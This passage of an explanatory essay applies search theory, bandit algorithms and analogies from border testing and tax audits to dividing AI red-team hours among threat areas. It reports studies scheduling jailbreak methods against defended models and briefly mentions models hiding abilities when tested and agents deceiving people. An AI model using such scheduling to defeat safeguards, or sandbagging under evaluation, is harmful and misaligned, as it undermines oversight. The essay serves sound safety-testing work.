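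The team can also choose a plan between these two. If it puts the chance of a swap at 20 percent, A's average weight is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33, and E's is 12. Applying Koopman's rule to the averages gives A 384 hours, B 284, C 145, D 6 and E 181. This plan leaves 22.4 if the ranking is right and 31.4 if it is wrong, or 24.2 on average, compared with an average of 26.3 for the ranked plan. Moving hours to E does little harm if the ranking is right, because testers would have found little in the last hours on A, B and C.

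The team needs only the average weights, because it fixes the hours before it learns the true ones. The chance of missing a problem, exp(−*t*/*T*), doesn't depend on which weights turn out to be true, so the average of *w* exp(−*t*/*T*) is exp(−*t*/*T*) times the average of *w*. A problem gets the same number of hours whether its weight is certain to be 12 or could be 5 or 40 with an average of 12. Correlated errors don't change this, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the team can change its plan partway through, the uncertainty also matters, because it determines how much the team could learn from a pilot round.

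A plan that is best on average can still do worse than another in the case that occurs. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, Liang Hong (2026) gives an example with two locations, where the target is in the first and the searcher gives that location a probability of two-thirds. A plan that favours the first location more heavily than Koopman's rule allows has a 29 percent lower chance of missing the target than the plan that follows the rule. It would have done worse if the target had been in the second location. No plan can be best wherever the target is, because it would have to put all its effort in the right place from the start.

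Liang Hong also compares two ways of handling advisers who disagree. The searcher can average their probabilities and make one plan, or make a plan for each adviser and average the plans. Judged by the averaged probabilities, the first method is always at least as good, but the second can do better in reality. In the five-area example, averaging the ranked plan and its swapped version 80 to 20 gives E only 117 hours. Averaging the plans leaves 24.7 on average, compared with 24.2 from averaging the weights, but it leaves 21.9 rather than 22.4 if the original ranking is right. The difference is small enough that a team could use whichever method its experts find easier to agree on.

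Mistakes in the weights matter less when the team has more hours. With 5,000 hours, the ranked plan would leave 0.4 if the ranking were right and 0.9 if A and E were swapped.

### When the team does not know how quickly testing works

Koopman's rule needs a value of *T* for each area. The navy could measure how far away a lookout would notice a periscope, but a red team usually has to guess how many hours it needs to find a problem.

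Richardson and Belkin (1972), in *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width*, studied searches in which the detection rate is fixed but unknown. They mostly assumed that the rate follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. In a simple case with an average rate of one find per 200 hours, the chance of missing a problem after *t* hours is 1/(1 + *t*/200), compared with exp(−*t*/200) if the rate is known to equal that average. After 450 hours, the chance is 31 percent instead of 11, because testers find the easy problems early and those that remain are mostly hard.

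In the five-area example, the best plan for this case gives A 486 hours, B 285, C 143, and D and E 43 each. It leaves a remaining risk of 34.0, and the original ranked plan would leave 34.1. Not knowing *T* therefore barely changes how the team should divide its hours, but the remaining risk is 60 percent higher than the team would have calculated.

The order of work changes more. D and E now get their first hour after 649 hours instead of 832, because the return on the top areas drops quickly at first. *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans*, a technical note on Richardson and Belkin's paper, found a similar pattern. Greater uncertainty makes a search spread outwards faster at first, and more slowly only after the search has failed for some time. This finding qualified Richardson and Belkin's claim that greater uncertainty slows the spread.

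Doubt about the tests matters more when it is concentrated in one area. Suppose there is an even chance that the tests for B cannot find the problem at all, perhaps because the model hides the ability when it recognises a test. Testing can then affect only half of B's expected risk, so the team should assign hours as if B's weight were 10 instead of 20. More hours with the same tests cannot reduce the other 10 units, so the team would do better to spend money on a new test.

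The exponential curve also assumes that the first hour is the most productive. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) notes that the curve suits many military searches but has drawbacks elsewhere, and extends the theory to other curves. Many red-team tests need preparation before they can find anything. If each area needs 40 hours of preparation, the ranked plan wastes the 34 hours it gives to each of D and E. The best plan then tests only A, B and C, and leaves 23.8.

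### Minimum hours for every area

If the team cannot put a probability on the swap, it can compare plans by regret, which is the extra risk a plan leaves compared with the best plan for the true weights. The best plan leaves a risk of 21.1 whether or not A and E are swapped. The ranked plan has a regret of zero if the ranking is right and 25.9 if it is wrong, and the equal split has a regret of 8.3 in both cases.

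The plan with the smallest worst-case regret gives A and E 296 hours each, B 273, C 134 and D none. Its regret is 4.3 whether the ranking is right or wrong. A team that thought a swap was 50% likely would get the same plan by averaging the weights.

E's 296 hours support guaranteeing time to low-ranked areas, but D has the same estimated weight and gets nothing, because the calculation allowed for an error in E's weight and not in D's. If either D or E might have changed places with A, the plan gives A, D and E 213 hours each, B 250 and C 111. If the five weights could be in any order, the plan splits the hours equally. The case for a minimum in every area therefore depends on how plausible it is that any one of them is badly underrated.

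A simpler approach is to guarantee each area 100 hours and divide the rest using Koopman's rule. The table compares the remaining risk under each plan.

| Plan | Ranking right | A and E swapped | Average at a 20% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked plan | 21.1 | 47.0 | 26.3 |
| 100-hour minimum | 21.9 | 38.5 | 25.2 |
| Averaged weights | 22.4 | 31.4 | 24.2 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 25.4 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
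| Equal split | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

Setting a minimum makes the result 0.8 worse if the ranking is right and 8.5 better if it is wrong, so it is worth doing once the chance of a swap exceeds about 8 percent. If that chance is 20 percent, averaging the weights works even better, but the team has to know which area it has probably underrated, whereas a minimum protects both D and E.

Minimum shares use more of the budget as the list grows. If the team adds five more areas with a weight of 1 each, a 100-hour minimum uses the entire budget. The total remaining risk is then 51.6, compared with 26.1 if the team ignores the new areas and keeps the ranked plan.

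After 2001, Congress guaranteed each state 0.75 percent of the United States' counterterrorism grant money, and the formula divided 40 percent of the total equally, whatever a state's size or risk. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, quotes an official in a rural county of Washington State who said that they were receiving equipment they would not use and that Seattle needed it more. A separate programme for the cities at highest risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. Bier also cites the argument that such minimums may win the political support needed for more urgent spending. A red team could face similar pressure to spread its hours if each threat area has its own specialists, since few of them will agree that their area deserves none.

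The team can save hours by guaranteeing time only to areas whose risk weight could plausibly turn out to be much higher. The guaranteed minimum should be long enough for a working test, because 20 hours are useless if preparation takes 40.

### Proportional sampling in software testing

Software testers often divide a program's possible inputs into groups and choose some tests from each. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reviews proofs about how many tests each group should get when testers know nothing about where the faults are. If the number is proportional to the size of the group, testers are at least as likely to find a failure as they would be by picking inputs at random from the whole program, wherever the failures are. No other allocation guarantees this.

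Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, 900 in a large group and 100 in a small one, and 90 of the inputs cause a failure. Ten random tests find at least one failure about 61 percent of the time. If all the failures are in the large group, a proportional split of nine tests and one also succeeds about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than random testing. An equal split of five tests per group succeeds only 41 percent of the time. If all the failures are in the small group, the proportional split succeeds 90 percent of the time and the equal split almost always does. The proportional split never does worse than random testing, but the equal split can.

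Exact proportions are often impossible because each group must get a whole number of tests. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure that first gives every group one test, then gives each further test to the group with the lowest sampling rate so far. When few inputs fail, this maximises the number of failures the tester can expect to find in the worst case.

The gains are modest. In one set of experiments that Chen and colleagues review, a refined version of the method improved on random testing by 7.5 percent on average. *PSALM* (2025) extended the guarantee to metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs produce outputs that are related as expected, so testers don't need to know the correct output for each input. In trials on eight programs with 184 faulty versions, it generally did better than existing methods.

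Unlike groups of inputs, threat areas have no natural size, since nobody can count the possible prompts about biological weapons and compare them with the prompts about fraud. Their failures also differ in severity, but the guarantee concerns finding at least one failure of any kind, so a rude answer counts as much as a working weapon design. Chen and colleagues recommend proportional sampling for testers with no information about the failures, and accept that testers with good reasons for another allocation should keep it. A red team with even rough risk weights has some information about which areas matter more, but it may have none within a single area. In that case, proportional sampling is a sensible way to cover the area's different languages, tools or types of request.

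Dividing hours in proportion to risk weight sounds similar to Koopman's rule, but it is a different rule. In the five-area example, it gives A 500 hours, B 250, C 125, and D and E 63 each. The remaining total risk is 21.7 if the ranking is right, only 0.6 more than under Koopman's rule, and 44.4 if A and E are swapped. The proportional split does worse on a small budget. With 100 hours, it reduces the total risk by 12.1, while Koopman's rule puts every hour into A and reduces it by 15.7.

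### Attackers who choose the least guarded target

In Koopman's basic model, a submarine's probable location does not depend on where the searchers plan to look. But someone who wants to misuse an AI model can try several kinds of harm and settle on whichever works. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) analyse this kind of problem in *Choosing What to Protect*. In their model, a defender divides resources between several locations without knowing how much the attacker values each one. The attacker sees the defences and then chooses a target.

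In this model, protecting one target makes an attack on the others more likely. Suppose an attack on either of two targets would succeed half the time, and the attacker values them at 10 and 8. The attacker chooses the first, where the expected gain is 5, over the second, where it is 4. If the defender cuts the chance of success at the first target to 30 percent, the expected gain there falls to 3 and the attacker moves to the second. If the defender would lose 10 at the first target and 20 at the second, the defender's expected loss rises from 5 to 10. Bier and colleagues conclude that a defender may sometimes prefer to leave a target more vulnerable, even if protecting it would cost nothing.

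They also find that leaving some locations undefended can be best, so the possibility of a strategic attacker does not by itself justify a minimum everywhere. If the targets differ greatly in value and money is short, the defender should concentrate on the valuable ones. Bier's 2005 paper adds that defending very many similar targets one by one is hopeless, and that making every attack more costly may be better. The nearest equivalent for a red team is to test safeguards that protect many areas at once, since one universal jailbreak could defeat all of them.

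Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compare risks that arise by chance with risks posed by an adversary, when each unit of spending has a constant effect. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they do the most good, while the best policy against an adversary spreads them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy divides resources in proportion to risk, which is the common practice.

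In the five-area example, the two aims happen to agree. The ranked plan leaves a remaining risk of 4.2 in every area, so an attacker who wants to do the most expected harm gains nothing by choosing one over another. The aims diverge when some areas are harder to test. If A's *T* is 400 hours instead of 200, Koopman's rule gives A 564 hours and leaves a risk of 9.8 there, about twice as much as anywhere else. To minimise the expected harm a strategic attacker could do, the team would instead give A 708 hours, B 215 and C 77, which leaves no area above 6.8 but raises the total remaining risk from 29.3 to 30.4.

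The appropriate aim depends on the danger. Accidents, such as a model deleting files by mistake, are not aimed at the areas testers neglected, so Koopman's sum is the right measure for them. For deliberate misuse, the largest remaining weakness matters more. Even then, an attacker who wants money may have no use for a biological weapon, however poorly guarded that area is.

### Hours for dangers that are not on the list

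Liang Hong proves that the chance of Koopman's plan finding the target approaches 100% as the hours increase without limit, even if the weights are wrong. But the proof applies only if the searcher gave the target's true location some weight, and unlisted dangers have none.

To include such dangers, the team can add open-ended testing as a sixth area, whose weight *u* is the total risk from everything unlisted. Finding an unlisted danger probably takes longer, so suppose *T* is 1,000 hours. The first hour is then worth *u*/1,000. In the ranked plan, the last hour in each of the five areas is worth 4.2/200, or 0.021. Open-ended testing gets any hours only if *u* exceeds about 21, a fifth of all the risk, listed and unlisted.

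Even a much larger unlisted risk would not justify giving the whole budget to open-ended testing. If *u* is 40, as large as A's weight, the best plan gives 281 hours to open-ended testing and none to D or E. The total remaining risk is 58.3, compared with 61.1 if the team does no open-ended testing.

The threshold depends heavily on the budget and on *T*. With 2,000 hours, testers come closer to exhausting the listed areas, and the threshold falls to 7.8, or 9 percent of all the risk. With 100 hours, it is 121, which is more than all the listed risk. With the original 1,000 hours, it would be 10.6 if *T* were 500 and 42 if *T* were 2,000.

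A fifth of the risk could plausibly be unlisted, but that figure can't be derived from existing data. The AI Risk Repository's coverage figures count groups of risks without weighting them by harm. The known cases of unlisted behaviour, such as o3's false claims, mostly did limited harm each time. A team that has recently updated its list for a familiar kind of model could reasonably put the share below a fifth. A higher share is easier to defend if the model can do things its predecessors could not.

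The calculation also undervalues open-ended testing by giving every unlisted danger the same *T*. Suppose *u* is only 10, but a quarter of that risk comes from behaviour that testers would find in 100 hours on average, and the rest takes 2,000. The first hour is then worth 2.5/100 + 7.5/2,000 = 0.029, which is more than the last hour in any listed area. A short period of open-ended testing would be worthwhile even though *u* is less than half the threshold of 21. The return falls as testers find the easier problems, so this supports dozens of hours, not several hundred.

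The model also understates the value of searching outside the list, because it counts only the harm that a discovery prevents in the current system. A newly discovered danger can go on the list for later systems, where a targeted test may find it much faster. But the model overstates that value by assuming that hours in the listed areas never reveal anything else. AISI's test of hacking ability revealed agents deceiving real people, so ordinary testing already finds some unlisted dangers, provided that someone reads the records.

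## Moving hours as results come in

The plans in the five-area example fix every area's hours before testing starts. A team that can change its plan partway through can also spend some of its hours finding out whether the ranking is right.

### What a pilot is worth

If there is a 20 percent chance that the ranking has areas A and E swapped, the remaining risk averages 24.2 under the best fixed plan. A team that knew the true order could lower it to 21.1 in either case.

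Suppose a pilot of *h* hours would reveal the true order but find no problems itself. The team would have 1,000 − *h* hours left, and the best plan for that order would leave a risk of about 21.1 × exp(*h*/1,000). This reaches 24.2 when *h* is 137, so the pilot is worth up to about 137 of the 1,000 hours.

The number of hours worth spending on the pilot depends on how uncertain the ranking is. The pilot is worth up to 51 hours at a 5 percent chance of a swap, and up to 186 at 50 percent. Its value also depends on what the team would do without it. At a 20 percent chance of a swap, a team that would follow its ranking leaves 26.3 on average, so it should be willing to spend about 218 hours on the pilot.

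Few pilots give a conclusive answer. Suppose this one is right four times in five. It will indicate a swap 32 percent of the time, and half of those results will be false alarms. When it indicates no swap, there is still a 6 percent chance of one. If the pilot took no time, the team could use its result to bring the average remaining risk down to 23.4, so the pilot is worth spending only about 35 hours on. A slower, accurate pilot is often a better choice than a quick, unreliable one. In practice, either kind will also find some problems, which partly offsets the hours it uses.

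### Three rules for choosing the next test

A team that runs a pilot learns first and does the main testing afterwards. In the multi-armed bandit problem, every test is part of the main testing and also adds information. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. Each pull may win money and also gives the gambler a little information about that machine. In red teaming, each machine, or "arm", can stand for a threat area or a testing method, and a win is a problem found.

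A rule is usually measured by its regret. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the gap between the wins from always playing the best arm, or method, and the expected wins from following the rule. If one method succeeds in 30 percent of attempts and another in 10 percent, a team that splits 100 attempts equally can expect 20 successes. Using only the better method would give an expected 30, so the regret is 10.

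The simplest rule, known as epsilon-greedy, is to pick an area at random with probability ε and otherwise pick the one with the best record so far. If ε is 0.1 and there are five areas, each area gets at least 20 of 1,000 attempts on average. This prevents the feedback loop in which an area that looked empty at the start never gets tested again. But the rule is wasteful, because random attempts go equally to areas the team already understands and areas it has barely tested, and the share of random attempts never falls.

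An upper confidence bound (UCB) directs the exploration better. The team gives each arm a score and plays the arm with the highest one. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, use the standard formula:

score = (success rate so far) + *c* × √(ln *n* / *nᵢ*)

Here *n* is the total number of attempts, *nᵢ* is the number on this arm, and *c* sets how much the team values exploration. Suppose method X has succeeded in 24 of 80 attempts and method Y in 3 of 20. With *c* at √2, X scores 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64 and Y scores 0.15 + 0.68 = 0.83, so the team tries Y next. It would do so even if Y had never succeeded, since 0.68 is still more than 0.64. With *c* at 0.5, X would score higher, at 0.42 to Y's 0.39. The choice of *c* can therefore change which method the team tries next, and the formula doesn't specify what *c* should be.

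Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. The team describes its belief about each arm's success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The curve has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). Before each choice, the team draws one random rate from each arm's curve and plays the arm with the highest draw. A success adds 1 to that arm's α, and a failure adds 1 to its β.

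The curves can start from past results. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) sets α to 5*p* + 1 and β to 5(1 − *p*) + 1, where *p* is the success rate in earlier tests. If X used to succeed 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent, X starts at Beta(4, 3) and Y at Beta(3, 4). X gets the higher draw 72 percent of the time. Suppose six attempts with X on a new model bring one success and five failures. X moves to Beta(5, 8), and its mean falls from 57 to 38 percent. Y stays at Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 43 percent, and now gets the higher draw 57 percent of the time. X still gets it the other 43 percent of the time, so the team keeps testing X and will find out if the five failures were bad luck.

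### Tests of the rules on language models

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tests what happens to a ranking when conditions change. A tester has 30 known methods for getting past a model's safeguards and may try five of them on each harmful request. The paper compares four ways to choose which methods to try. The historical order ranks them by how often they succeeded on 50 other requests. Thompson sampling starts from the same record and updates it after each request. In the third approach, the language model GPT-4o receives the record and descriptions of the methods, then ranks them for the request at hand. The fourth combines GPT-4o's judgement with feedback from earlier requests.

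The table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of the five attempts succeeded.

| Model and defence | Historical order | Thompson sampling | Language model's judgement | Judgement and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none added | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B, none added | 90 | 87 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2, none added | 77 | 77.6 | 79 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with Backtranslation | 62 | 62.2 | 67 | 67 |
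| GPT-5.2 with SmoothLLM | 51 | 54.8 | 54 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 with LlamaGuard | 19 | 25.4 | 28 | 34.6 |

The old ranking was least accurate against LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful content. The method that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. Part of the fall from 77 to 19 percent reflects a stronger defence, which no reordering could undo, but the last column shows that a better order would have recovered some of the loss.

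Thompson sampling did slightly worse than the old order where that order was still good. On Gemma, it succeeded on 87 percent of requests instead of 90, and its first attempt succeeded on 50 percent instead of 59. It checks the order through random draws, which sometimes put a poor method ahead of a good one.

Thompson sampling's average gain of 6.4 points under LlamaGuard is not secure, because the result varied by about as much, seven points, across the five request orders tried. With judgement and feedback together, the result varied by only one point, but the ranking model processed about 11,800 tokens (pieces of text) per request. That is more than the attempts themselves used, although about 90 percent of the ranking model's tokens came from a cheaper cache.

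All 30 methods were already known, and every success counted equally, whatever the request. The results can therefore help a team order tests within an area, but they are of little use for dividing time between areas such as biological weapons and fraud.

Horal and colleagues compared the rules in an Amazon contest in which teams attacked coding assistants with a limited number of conversations. In their trials, a planner tried seven strategies in rotation over 200 conversations, then chose the strategy for 200 more. These are the success rates in the second 200, as judged by other AI models.

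| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue in rotation | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Fixed random share | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

Adapting helped most on Claude, where rotation would give about 116 successes over all 400 conversations and rotation followed by Thompson sampling would give about 199. On Llama, where nearly every strategy worked, the totals are 312 and 324. Which of the three adaptive rules was used mattered less than adapting at all.

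Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the contest because it kept testing more of the strategies, though it did not have the highest rate on every model. On Llama, the fixed random share put 147 of its 200 conversations into one strategy. Thompson sampling put 121 into the same strategy and never used two of the others, while UCB put 57 into its most-used strategy. But when the planner also had to choose among ten categories of harm, UCB spread its conversations almost evenly, because the exploration bonus stays large for every arm when there are many arms and few attempts. UCB learned little from those conversations, and the fixed random share did best.

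In *Red-Bandit*, the arms are ten versions of an AI model, each trained to write prompts in one style. With one attempt per request on GPT-4o, UCB succeeded 30 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a rival method that did not adapt. With ten attempts, UCB succeeded 93 percent of the time and the rival 82 percent. Ziakas and colleagues acknowledge that a small budget may run out before the rule has identified the best style. They counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as a success, so the rates are better for comparing methods than for judging how dangerous GPT-4o is.

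They also measured how much the bandit added, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. With untrained prompt writers, choosing by bandit instead of at random raised first-attempt success from 38.5 to 50.9 percent. With trained writers, the increase was only from 55.8 to 58.7 percent. Training the writers without the bandit raised success from 38.5 to 55.8 percent, more than adding the bandit without training, so a team with poor tools may gain more from better tools than from a better schedule.

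### Coronavirus tests at the Greek border

Greece faced the same allocation problem in the summer of 2020, when it reopened to tourists and could test only about one in six arriving households. About two in 1,000 travellers carried the coronavirus without symptoms. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes how it worked.

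Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva grouped them into types, mostly by country and region, and used recent tests to estimate how common infection was in each type. Because many types had few travellers, it pulled their estimates towards the average, much as Smith and Winkler's correction does for risk weights. It gave each type a score that combined the estimated rate with its uncertainty, and assigned tests to the types with the highest scores. Some tests therefore went to types whose estimated rates were not especially high but were very uncertain. Without those tests, an outbreak in a rarely tested country could have gone unnoticed for days.

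Laboratories took up to two days to return results. A simple rule would have kept sending tests to the same uncertain group before those results arrived, so Eva took into account the information likely to come from tests already under way. A red team needs a similar correction if several people choose their next task from the same list on the same morning.

Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues used Eva's known chance of testing each type to estimate what random testing would have found. If Eva tested half of a group, each infection found there stands for two in the whole group. In August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infections as random testing would have with the same number of tests. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on published cases, deaths or the share of positive tests in each country.

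The advantage shrank when tests were less scarce. In October, with fewer arrivals and nearly a third of travellers tested, Eva's advantage fell to a factor of 1.36 over random testing and between 1.09 and 1.14 over the published figures. If a country could test everyone, the choice of whom to test would not matter. Likewise, in the five-area example, a mistaken ranking does little harm with 5,000 hours.

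The published figures were a poor guide to who was infected. Bastani and colleagues trained models on them to separate high-risk countries from low-risk ones. Given one of each, the models picked the riskier country 50 to 52 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The figures lagged behind infections among travellers, most often by nine days, and they covered a different population, since people with symptoms are more likely to get tested at home. Public benchmark scores may have similar faults as a guide to a particular product, because they measure a model without its tools, users or safeguards.

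Exploratory tests can look wasteful to officials who want to catch infections. Eva's designers showed them the range around each estimate and explained that a group with a wide range might be much riskier than its middle value suggested. The designers chose a fixed score over Thompson sampling partly because it is easier to explain than a random draw. A red-team leader who moves ten hours from cyberattack to a quiet area may have to explain the decision in the same way.

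*Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, found that only a small number of studies had solved large problems in practice, and it singles out the Greek system as an impressive exception. But the Greek system had advantages that a red team lacks. Each traveller took the same kind of test, an infection counted the same wherever it turned up, and thousands of results came back each day. A round of red teaming may produce a few dozen findings that vary greatly in importance.

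### Random and targeted tax audits

The US tax agency, the IRS, uses audits to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. Traditionally, it used targeted audits for the first purpose and a separate random sample for the second. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency to see whether one set of audits could do both.

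The researchers tested the rules on past audits instead of running a live trial. The IRS had already audited a random sample of returns for each year from 2006 to 2014, so the researchers had the result for every return a rule could select. For each year, they used each rule to select 600 returns from more than 10,000, and supplied the results only after a delay. For the first two years, they selected returns at random under every rule.

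| Rule | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted return first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mixed sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The mixed method groups returns by predicted unpaid tax, picks a group at random with higher odds for groups with larger predicted amounts, and then picks a return at random within that group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can weight the results as Bastani and colleagues did. The method found 5 percent less money and removed nearly all the systematic error.

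Suppose a red team has a list of 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk tasks. It tests each high-risk task with a probability of one in two and each low-risk task with a probability of one in 20, which comes to about 14 tests. To account for the tasks it didn't test, it counts each high-risk failure as two and each low-risk failure as 20. If it finds five high-risk failures and one low-risk failure, it estimates 5 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 30 failures in the whole list. Such estimates are right on average, but here the single low-risk failure raises the estimate from 10 to 30.

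The last column of the table shows the same weakness. A single estimate from mixed sampling was typically off by 31 percent, while one from always choosing the highest prediction, which is biased, was off by about 19 percent once its bias and spread are combined. The advantage reverses when a team can average several rounds, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. With four independent estimates, the typical error would be about 16 percent for mixed sampling and 17 percent for the biased method. Henderson and colleagues regard a method without a guarantee against bias as unacceptable for many public purposes, but a red team with only one round before a release might reasonably choose the biased method.

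Always choosing the highest prediction also found the most money, which is surprising for a rule with no planned exploration. Henderson and colleagues think it did well because it explores by accident, since taxpayers change from year to year and the predictions are often wrong. They warn that this may not hold in a larger population.

The UCB rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, audited more people with high incomes but recovered slightly less money than the rule with no bonus. Audits of large incomes give erratic results, and the formula counted this variation as uncertainty that more audits would reduce. A red team could make the same mistake with a model that answers a certain kind of request unpredictably, because more attempts would measure the unpredictability but not remove it.

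The IRS then tried a version of the idea on real taxpayers. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the agency chose 4,000 returns from tax year 2019 with its old method and another 4,000 with AI models. It drew 1,500 of the second group at random from the whole population, with more weight on returns that might reveal new kinds of underpayment, and chose the other 2,500 for their high expected yield. This resembles a testing budget that reserves 37.5 percent for weighted random draws.

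GAO's report does not show whether the live version worked better. The IRS stopped using the old method after that one year, before the results were complete, and GAO found the agency had no plan for evaluating the new one. Officials said early data looked as they had hoped. A red team that adopts an adaptive rule should keep some tests on the old schedule for a while and decide beforehand what result would make it switch back.

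### Finding the most and learning the most

The tax study separates finding successes from comparing success rates, two aims that bandit rules tend to merge. Suppose X succeeds in 30 percent of attempts and Y in 20 percent. With 90 attempts on X and 10 on Y, a team can expect 29 successes, but the standard error of the measured difference in success rates is 13.5 percentage points, larger than the true difference of 10 points. With 50 attempts on each, the team can expect 25 successes, four fewer, but the standard error falls to 8.6 points.

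In an experiment reported in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an automated system made 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B, drawing on about 50,000 harmful requests. Choosing at random gave 876 successes, which covered 864 different requests. A form of Thompson sampling that leaned towards exploitation gave 4,500 successes but covered only 1,052 requests. When the researchers made the same rule explore more, it had about a third as many successes (1,552) but revealed a wider range of weaknesses, covering 1,321 requests.

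Which result is better depends on how the developer will use it. Thousands of similar successes are useful training data for fixing one weakness. For a release decision, the 200th example of that weakness adds almost nothing, and it is more useful to know how many other weaknesses there are. Learning is also more useful early in a round, when there is time to act on it, or when the same tests will guide work on the next model. On its last day, a team should test where it expects to find the most problems.

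### What breaks the rules in practice

Bandit rules favour areas where attempts often succeed, but the most serious problems are often rare. Suppose attempts at fraud succeed 30 percent of the time and each success does 1 unit of harm, while attempts in a more dangerous area succeed 0.5 percent of the time and each success does 1,000 units. Each attempt in the dangerous area uncovers 5 units of harm on average, against 0.3 for fraud. But 100 attempts there have a 61 percent chance of finding nothing, so a bandit rule could still abandon the area even if it counted harm instead of successes. The team can avoid this by keeping its estimate of harm separate, using results to update only the estimated probability of a problem, and using bandit rules to choose between areas or methods of similar severity.

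The rules also rely on past success predicting future success. If an area has only one serious problem, more hours there are wasted once the team has found it and the developer has fixed it. If a poorly built safeguard has left many problems in the area, one find is a good reason to stay. A bandit rule keeps the team there in both cases. Before following it, the team should check whether the find points to a wider weakness, which a few varied attempts nearby will often show.

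How much a team learns from finding nothing depends on how likely its tests were to detect a problem. In the earlier example, cyberattack had a 30 percent chance of containing a serious problem, a harm of 50 and a weight of 15. Suppose the team tests it for 200 hours, the average time needed to find such a problem, and finds nothing. The chance that it contains a serious problem falls to 14 percent, and its weight falls to 6.8. If there was an even chance that the tests could not detect the problem at all, the weight falls only to 11.3, and moving the hours elsewhere would be much harder to justify.

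Tax auditors have tried to measure how much they miss. GAO reports that a statistical correction for underpayment that examiners missed raises the estimate of underpayment by individuals from $145 billion a year to $278 billion. The correction is uncertain, and the IRS has not worked out what causes the gap. Automated red teams depend on AI judges, which also miss failures. When Horal and colleagues compared judges for detecting harmful explanations, one caught 67 percent of them and another only 27 percent. With the weaker judge, an area where 40 percent of attempts succeed would appear to have a success rate of about 11 percent, and a bandit algorithm would soon shift effort away from it.

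People cannot move between areas as easily as computing power can. A virologist with 50 spare hours is of little use for finding software flaws. Similarly, when two groups of IRS examiners reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, the specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally picked out different issues from the general examiners, according to GAO. Moving a generalist into an area therefore changes which problems the team can find there, as well as how many hours the area gets.

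Moving a small number of hours can still bring much of the benefit. Suppose the team in the five-area example learns at the start that A and E have changed places, but most of its hours belong to specialists. The remaining risk is 47.0 if the team can move no hours and 21.1 if it can move all of them. Moving 100 hours from A to E lowers the risk to 34.1, which is half of the possible improvement, and moving 200 lowers it to 26.5, or four-fifths. This assumes that the people who move are as good at testing E as its own specialists. Even if they are slower, the gain is a reason to hire a few generalists and leave some computing time unassigned.

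Each new model or safeguard makes old results less reliable. In the contest Horal and colleagues entered, their success rate fell from 35 percent in the second tournament to 12 percent in the third, as the defending teams learned from earlier attacks. A bandit that gives old results full weight adjusts slowly to such changes. Suppose X succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts on the old model and Y in 40 of 100. If the team counts every attempt in full, X has to fail 50 times in a row on the new model before its mean drops below Y's. If the team keeps the same rates but gives them the weight of only five attempts, as in the scheduling study, three failures are enough.

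The team should keep using its old results. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, Thompson sampling succeeded on 78 percent of requests to the undefended GPT-5.2 when it started from the historical record, and on 64 percent when it started from nothing. The team should give the old results a low weight, though, and lower it further in the areas where the new model or its safeguards have changed most.

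## Searching for dangers that are not on the list

A bandit rule can only move hours between areas already on the list. To find an unlisted danger, a team has to use its reserve for searches that do not start from the ranking. People can explore the model freely, other AI models can invent tests for it, and records of ordinary use can reveal problems that no tester thought to look for.

### Paying people for confident errors

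*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game for testing software that classifies web pages. One classifier was meant to detect hate speech so that advertisers could keep their adverts away from it. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contained any. If such a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of hateful pages and 95 percent of harmless ones, someone checking random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page it had missed. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages it had wrongly flagged.

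Testers often save time by checking the pages on which a classifier is least sure. This finds more errors, but testers could already suspect them from the low confidence scores. Attenberg and colleagues looked for errors that the classifier made with high confidence, which they called unknown unknowns. Their term covers less than "unlisted dangers" does, since everyone knew that the classifier might miss hate speech, but nobody knew which kinds it missed.

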